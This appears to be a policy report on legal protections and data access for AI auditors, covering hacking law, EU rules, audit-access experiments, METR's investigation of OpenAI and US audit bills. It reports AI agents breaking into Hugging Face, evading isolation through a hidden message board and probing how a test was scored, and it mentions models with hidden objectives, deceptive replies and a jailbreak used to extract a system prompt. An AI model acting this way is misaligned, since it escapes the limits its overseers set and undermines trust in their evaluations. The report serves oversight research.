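The British government has proposed a narrow defense to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the country's main hacking law. The plan, which would be part of a forthcoming National Security Bill, would protect only British nationals with a current chartered accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. Roughly 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals would qualify, according to *Policy Pulse*, which summarized the plan in July 2026.

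Even those 300 could only scan systems connected to the internet. They could not use automated tools, and would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without confirming it or assessing how serious it was. Jen Ellis, who campaigns for changes to the law, warned that the design would "criminalise the individual, not the act." Accreditation would let prosecutors quickly tell who qualifies, but an unaccredited researcher could commit a crime by doing exactly what an accredited one did legally.

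Portugal amended its cybercrime law by decree-law in December 2025 so that people who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest do not face punishment for acts that would otherwise be crimes. To qualify, they must do only what is necessary to find the flaw, and they must report it immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center. They may not profit beyond their normal pay or use methods such as phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a service. They must also keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

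These conditions are clear enough for a researcher to follow without a lawyer. But they suit a software bug better than a finding of bias, which may have no definite fix and is useful mainly if the public sees the evidence. The law also does not stop a company from suing.

European Union law has done more to organize the reporting of flaws than to protect the people who find them. Under NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, each member state names a coordinator to help researchers and companies deal with each other, but national law still decides whether a researcher has committed a crime. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of digital products to report, within 24 hours, vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This requirement gives researchers no defense against a lawsuit. As of late July, the official reporting platform was not yet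 running, according to *Policy Pulse*.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what auditors want. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give qualified outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

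OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The ban on technical retaliation should cover account closures, which none of the American measures address. The limit on delay is better for evaluators than the consent requirement in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty. But companies choose evaluators using their own published criteria, and the commitments concern severe, large-scale risks, so an uninvited researcher who studies bias would probably not benefit.

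### Claims that one study could face

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants to know whether a chatbot suggests lower asking salaries to job applicants with Hispanic names. The researcher opens several accounts under invented names. The company closes them and sends a letter ordering the researcher to stop. The researcher opens another account, uses a jailbreak to obtain the system prompt, and collects 5,000 answers with a script. The researcher then publishes the data, having overlooked a real person's home address in them.

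| Claim or penalty | Justice Department policy | Copyright Office's 2024 opinion | The social media bill, if extended to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecution for using invented names | Should prevent it | No effect | Would bar it |
| Federal prosecution for continuing after the letter | Helps only if a bias study counts as security research | No effect | Would bar it |
| Company's CFAA suit | No effect | No effect | Would bar it |
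| Company's section 1201 suit over the jailbreak | No effect | Gives the researcher a good argument, though a weaker one for the system prompt | Depends on whether jailbreaks are a recognized method |
| Company's contract suit over how the researcher collected the answers | No effect | No effect | Would bar it |
| Company's trade secret suit over the system prompt | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
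| Privacy suit over the published address | No effect | No effect | Probably no effect, because the bill protects collecting data, not publishing it |
| Account closure | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The foreign measures would add little, even if the researcher worked in Europe. The British defense would exclude anyone who used a script. The Portuguese defense would help only if a court treated bias as a vulnerability. The EU code would restrain the company from closing accounts only if the company had accepted the researcher as an evaluator.

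A recent case shows how much damage the trade secret and contract claims could do. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology published a method for breaking into certain iPhones. Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, sued the next month, alleging that the method came from confidential work that Mario Del Gaudio had seen as its contractor. Paradigm Shift said its research was independent. According to *Policy Pulse*, a federal judge in Georgia found that Magnet would probably succeed on its trade secret and contract claims, and ordered the defendants to take down the article and code before any trial.

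Del Gaudio had worked for the company under contract, so the case is a more direct warning for contracted auditors than for uninvited researchers. But the salary researcher also agreed to a contract when signing up for the chatbot, and then extracted something the chatbot's company had tried to hide.

The researcher could avoid the trade secret claim by leaving the system prompt alone, and the privacy claim by checking the data more carefully before publishing it. A breach of contract would be much harder to avoid, because the study depends on invented names and automated collection, and the company's terms may forbid both.

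## What auditors need to see and how access is granted

Protection from lawsuits would let the researcher finish the study of the chatbot's salary advice, but it would not by itself let them find out why the chatbot suggests lower salaries to some applicants or whether the company already knew. An auditor can see a model's inner workings, its training data or the company's internal complaints only if the company provides them, either by agreement or because a law requires it.

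### Four kinds of access

Black-box access lets an auditor check claims about how a product behaves. A company may say that its chatbot gives the same salary advice whatever ethnicity an applicant's name suggests. Internal documents might describe tests of an older version, so the auditor has to test the current chatbot by sending it questions that differ only in the name.

Access to model internals means seeing the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and answering, or the weights (learned values) that determine them. This access can help an auditor check a claim that a model has no hidden objectives, since a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data discovered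 the objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the experiment doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough.

Training data and company records let an auditor check claims about what a company did in the past. A company may say that it never trained a model on users' private conversations, or that it fixed a flaw within a week of learning about it. An auditor cannot settle either claim from the model's answers, because the model may never repeat what it learned from a conversation and cannot show when staff first learned of the flaw.

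Interviews let an auditor check how people make decisions. A company may say that its safety team can stop a release, and may have written this into its procedures, but only the staff can tell the auditor whether they believe they could use that power, or whether someone talked them out of using it.

Anyone can inspect the internals of models that developers release for download, such as Meta's Llama. But a download doesn't give access to the developer's records or staff, so a researcher the company hasn't invited may be unable to check what it knew.

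### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested how much three resources improve an audit: access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the auditor's own tool). For each task, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied the three resources and ran each combination 64 times.

The probes had three tasks:

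- **Fairness:** estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes.
- **Manipulation:** tell whether a developer reported a model's real response to a query or swapped in its response to a different one. They trained 1,500 small models and chose swaps that would be hard to spot.
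- **Lies:** tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. They used four downloadable models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, which had answered true-or-false questions under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive.

For the fairness task, they measured the average error in the estimated gap. For the other tasks, they used AUROC, which in lie detection is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

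| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

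A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. Someone testing a chatbot for bias may therefore gain more from permission to send many prompts than from access to the model's internals. In the manipulation task, by contrast, a probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many predictions it was given.

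The lie detection results show how an auditor and a company might bargain. Suppose a company refuses to reveal any hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its model's computation, but offers 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. In the experiment, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, meaning that given 100 pairs of a lie and an honest reply, they would put about ten pairs in the wrong order. Probes with 100 transcripts and the layer nearest the output scored 0.92, or about eight mistakes. Probes with both 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98, or about two mistakes. The auditor should therefore ask for both, but the company could provide most of the benefit by revealing only one layer.

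That arrangement would not suit every model. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. On the Mistral model, deeper layers kept improving the scores, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

The probes were also much worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. With the most data and access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds, perhaps because those probes fit the details of the training lies too closely. An auditor seldom knows in advance how a model might lie, so the scores on unfamiliar lies are a better guide to how much access would help in practice.

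Two of the three tasks used tiny models that took only five inputs, and the third used a benchmark in which researchers had told the models when to lie. The probes also learned from correctly labeled examples, which a real auditor may not have. Many comparisons used whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they typically were. However, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of training data, company records or a longer audit. Their results support their recommendation that rules should set access, data and compute together for each type of audit, but do not provide amounts that a regulator could copy.

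### AI Assurance Levels

Auditors also have to decide how much to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Under their proposal, access would depend on the audit's level and scope, and could include model internals, training processes, records of how a company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

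| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can assess | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly a particular system | Yes; it matched the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
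| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead the auditor | No |

The AAL scale is useful because two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable AI, but they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organizationally out of reach for now. If so, nobody could yet perform the audit that a law requiring either level would mandate. The manipulation experiment shows part of the difficulty, since an auditor who sees only a model's answers may have no way to notice if the company has swapped them.

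### What OpenAI gave METR

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its position was otherwise close to a contracted auditor's, because OpenAI had to agree to the investigation's scope and METR's access.

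OpenAI provided:

- about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their raw reasoning;
- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorized message board;
- conversations with nine of its researchers;
- a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual cybersecurity filters, to help analyze the data.

The investigators could not send prompts to the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

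Even so, METR learned things from the records that nobody could have learned by testing a public chatbot. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that they seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

METR's requests for more data substantially expanded the evidence it could examine. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a broader search. METR then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity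 on the board.

Tracing the messages let METR check completeness without relying only on OpenAI's assurances. But OpenAI had extracted both sets of data. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but it could not search the original systems to confirm this. By the standard Brundage and colleagues set for AAL-4, METR had too little access to rule out deception.

METR also had too little time. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, whose mistakes took a while to catch. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

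METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also disclosed that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when making some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

### Protecting company secrets

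Companies object that auditors could expose trade secrets, help someone copy a model or violate users' privacy. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary access to a model to work out some of its hidden characteristics, extract its training data or train another model on its answers. But companies sell this kind of access to the public, so keeping auditors out would not remove the risk. The objection is stronger for weights and security records, which could do much more damage if they leaked.

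Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This makes leaks less likely but ties the auditors to the company's schedule and equipment.

Another option is to mediate the auditor's queries, so that the company or a piece of software searches the data and returns only the result. Brundage and colleagues propose AI-written summaries of information that is too sensitive to share directly. METR received about 1.2 million entries from the system that hosted the message board, and relied on mediated access for the other 18.8 million, which it worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine. In both cases the auditor has to trust whoever runs the search. The auditor could reduce the need for trust by checking a random sample of the original records, which might be only a small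 part of them.

Confidentiality duties can cover whatever the auditor still has to see. They suit personal data especially well, because an auditor can often check a claim without keeping names or publishing individual conversations. They should not hide harmful findings, so publication terms need as much care as access terms.

Social media companies raised similar objections to European access rules. They said their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. That weakens their objection to sharing the data they sell, but not to sharing private messages.

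### Three routes to access

A contract can give an auditor deep access quickly, as METR's did, but the company decides what to offer. A statute can require the company to give access, as a clause in Illinois's AI audit law does.

A regulator can demand records that a company would rather not share. In February 2026 Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide detailed figures on their content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful material. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

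Some regulators can share their power to compel access by appointing outside experts. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to a model's source code. Experts appointed this way come closest to an inspector's access, but the regulator chooses what to investigate. Compulsion can also be slow. Ofcom had to defend its demands in court for months after making them.

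Vetted-researcher schemes let the researcher choose the question and use the regulator's power to get the data. The most developed scheme is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

### How Article 40 works

Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is monthly use by 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission has now designated ChatGPT, but researchers cannot use Article 40 to study a chatbot with a small audience, however risky it is.

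For public data, such as posts that anyone can read, researchers apply directly to the company. They must meet most of the same conditions as vetted researchers, according to the European Commission (2025), but they do not have to work for a university. This route can therefore help some uninvited researchers.

For non-public data, a researcher needs a regulator's approval for a particular project:

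1. The researcher applies to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. Researchers outside the EU can also apply.
2. The regulator in the company's country decides whether the researcher and the project meet the seven conditions.
3. If they do, it sends the company a "reasoned request". In Ireland, where many of the companies are based, the company then "shall provide access to data", according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the law.
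4. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, enter mediation or challenge the request in court, according to the law firm Matheson. The regulator can withdraw the researcher's access later.

Companies can suggest how to protect the data, but the regulator decides, under detailed rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A company therefore cannot insist on conditions that would make the research impossible.

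The law is less clear about what researchers can request. Neither Article 40 nor the detailed rules define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this by offering only standardized, anonymous figures. The missing definition could matter even more for ChatGPT. A researcher might want the system prompt, internal test results or information about the model's hidden layers, and OpenAI could argue that some of these are not "data".

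### How regulators judge applications

The team whose TikTok application failed in February 2026 wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. They suspected that hidden payments to influencers and political livestreams had given some candidates an unfair advantage. They asked for public posts, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

The refusal was partly about paperwork. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, could not prove that they were eligible because they had submitted documents that were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The decision fell under Irish law and the Dutch regulator's opinion was not binding, although the team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the process.

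The regulator also wanted a better justification for the data and the time periods, stronger evidence of security, and a clearer account of what the team would publish. Writing for DSA Observatory, the researchers accepted much of the blame and advised others to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection staff from the start. That is easier for a large university than for a small research group. Refused applicants in Ireland have 14 days to request a review, according to the Law Reform Commission.

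Strict checks make sense for sensitive data, but the process has a bottleneck. In September 2025 the Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Researchers who want to compare several platforms must also file a separate application for each one.

### Results and enforcement so far

Most applications for non-public data that regulators had received by May 2026 concerned social media, and some included questions about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September.

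Researchers have had more success getting public data, though results vary widely by company. X had rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's notes from a conference in March 2026. Some of those figures come from researchers who chose to report their results, so they may not be representative. The policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes inconsistent application forms, delays and poor-quality data in the first year.

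The Commission has enforced the duty to share public data. It accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. The fine also covered X's paid verification badges and its advertising database, so it does not show how much the Commission would fine a company only for shutting out researchers. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

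The duty to share non-public data has not been similarly tested. Companies will have no reasoned request to resist until a regulator approves an application, so nobody yet knows whether an auditor could use Article 40 to get the internal records that a company most wants to keep private.

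## Laws that require AI companies to be audited

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must hire an auditor every year. A researcher can also obtain a platform's data under Article 40, with a regulator's approval, to answer a question the researcher has chosen. A legislature can adopt either the audit duty or the right of access without the other.

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to require AI companies to be audited. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed several similar national requirements. These measures create work for contracted auditors, but they don't give uninvited researchers access, and even a contracted auditor may have no protection if the company sues.

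### Whom Illinois requires to have an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but neither state requires an equivalent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

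The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would not have to be audited, however capable its model was.

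The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act. Under that section, the company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model and send summaries to the state of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

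A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The audit would therefore not cover a chatbot that suggests lower salaries to Hispanic applicants.

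Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework duty starts on January 1, 2028. The audit duty starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, including through experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of these models. The company chooses the auditor, which does not need a license. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

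The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. This right is broader than METR's when it investigated OpenAI's agents, because the company cannot limit the auditor to a few agreed questions if the audit requires more. But the act does not expressly mention interviews, tests of the model or access to its weights, so the auditor and the company could disagree about whether any of these count as necessary materials.

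The auditor also has no obvious way to enforce the right. The Illinois General Assembly left enforcement to the state's attorney general and stated that the act creates no private right to sue over violations. An auditor that thinks the company is withholding records can complain to the attorney general, say so in its report or resign.

To protect trade secrets and security, the company may restrict how the auditor takes notes and copies or removes documents. It may also require the auditor to work on its premises and keep information confidential. These limits make sense for model weights and security records, but they would make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding, because the company would hold most of the evidence.

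The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied;
- any material departures from the requirements, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its policies;
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor handled them;
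- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The description of methods could be especially useful because readers could tell from it whether the auditor tested the company's claims or only read its policies.

### Redactions and the missing protection

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company does the redacting itself and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

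Illinois has no guaranteed right to the unredacted report. The company must send a redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If either asks for access, the company may still apply the permitted redactions. But the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some of them. The attorney general might get an unredacted report through an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need a reason to investigate or sue.

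The act also gives the auditor no immunity, safe harbor or indemnity. Its ban on retaliation by developers protects developers' own employees who work on safety risks, not outside audit firms. A change to the state's whistleblower law bars employers from punishing employees who report violations of the act in good faith. This might protect an audit firm's employees from their employer, but it would not stop the AI developer from suing.

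Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model before finishing the safety tests its framework required. The auditor must describe this in its report, and the developer could owe a penalty for breaking its own framework. The developer redacts most of the description, saying the details would help hackers. The auditor thinks the redaction is unjustified, but has signed a confidentiality agreement. If it tells the attorney general anyway, the developer could sue for breach of contract and hire a different auditor the next year. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that hides a violation of the law, but the auditor would have to risk losing the case.

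Uninvited researchers benefit only from a channel that the state must set up for the public to report critical safety incidents. These include harm caused by a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures someone. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The researchers get no data from the company and no legal protection for the testing that revealed the problem.

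### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's experience suggests that an audit law can fail before redactions become an issue. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool favors candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates they use the tool.

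Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. Nearly all the published audits showed results better than a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish.

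The city did little to find out which employers were violating the law. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

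Local Law 144 also requires audits without giving auditors a right to the data they need. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with people who worked under the law, found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools. An employer may not control its vendor's records, so an auditor could lack necessary evidence even when the employer is willing to cooperate.

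Illinois avoids some of these problems. Its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than how much a tool influences a decision. Covered developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. But a developer that wrongly considers itself exempt would not appear on the list unless officials noticed.

### European audits and evaluations

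A missing audit is easier to notice under Article 37 of the DSA, because the European Commission publicly designates each platform and search engine that must have one. The company pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The company may not hamper or unduly influence the work. These terms give the auditor powers closer to an inspector's than the right to "materials" in Illinois does, but the auditor still works under contract, and Article 37 does not protect it from lawsuits.

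The auditor must give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must also recommend changes. The company then has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it will not and what it has done instead. Illinois requires auditors to recommend improvements but does not require developers to respond to them.

European regulators also see more than Illinois officials do. A company may remove confidential information from the version it publishes, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator. The first audited companies published their reports in late 2024. Unlike Local Law 144, Article 37 has produced a regular set of public audits. Platforms that publish these audits have not necessarily become safer, and designation does not ensure that an auditor asks the right questions.

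For AI models, the EU relies partly on its voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to promising evaluators access and no retaliation after a model's release. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, maintain suitable security, and agree to protect confidential information.

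A company can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks the company has already assessed under the code's criteria. The second is when the company searches early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also gives companies little reason to help end the shortage.

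### Proposals in Washington

No federal law requires AI developers to have independent audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors, with a deadline of December 31, 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so the auditors' access and protection will depend on their contracts.

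The first of the main proposals in Congress was a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), a name California also uses for auditors it designates. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft put its ban on retaliation against whistleblowers in a separate section from the audit rules.

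In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual outside compliance audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether it was controlling catastrophic risk well enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, puts roughly five companies in the "very large" group.

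These IVOs would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". This right is stronger than the one in Illinois because auditors would not have to wait for an annual review. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. The summary includes a ban on material misrepresentations in IVOs' reports, but no protection for IVOs against lawsuits from developers.

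*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that had appeared by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

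| Proposal | Who would check the company | What could follow a bad result | State audit laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed IVOs, which would report at least twice a year | A state or federal attorney general could go to court | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | An annual auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed IVO | The Commerce Secretary could temporarily suspend or restrict the model | New requirements blocked |
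| FRONTIER Act (latest version) | IVOs | The government could block a dangerous model | Stronger laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The government could refuse to approve the model's release | Stronger laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary could block the model's release | Stronger laws remain |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving evaluators the position of an inspector. Evaluators who were federal employees would also have an inspector's usual protection from personal liability. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three, but they say its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals give the evaluation work to officials or approved organizations, so uninvited researchers would still depend on existing protections.

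None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Cost

An audited company pays the auditor's fee and also spends staff time on the audit. METR's short investigation of OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access. A yearly audit of a whole company would probably cost far more. Illinois will also charge covered developers for the cost of administering the act.

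Supporters try to keep this burden away from small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stresses that the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. This is a good answer for the companies covered now, because a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company covered in Illinois 1% of its revenue, and OpenAI or Google a much smaller share. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

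A low penalty for skipping an audit could matter more than the high cost of having one. In Illinois, a company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a thorough audit costs more, a company might save money by skipping it or buying a superficial one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would make skipping an audit much more expensive.

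### Too few auditors

A law can require an audit before anyone knows how to do it well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to a blueprint for federal regulation, writing that the blueprint's main requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise says it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

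Illinois tries to deal with this by starting its audit requirement in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A fixed date may also persuade firms to hire and train people, since they can expect customers. By contrast, the federal task force set its December 31 deadline less than a month in advance, which leaves companies time for little more than signing contracts with existing organizations.

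The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also anticipated a shortage. Their July version would let IVOs subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for it, and would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry. These measures could spread scarce expertise and reveal a shortage, but would not supply the missing methods. Compliance audits are more feasible because it is easier to check whether a company ran the tests it promised than to decide whether those tests were good enough.

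### Audits that only check boxes

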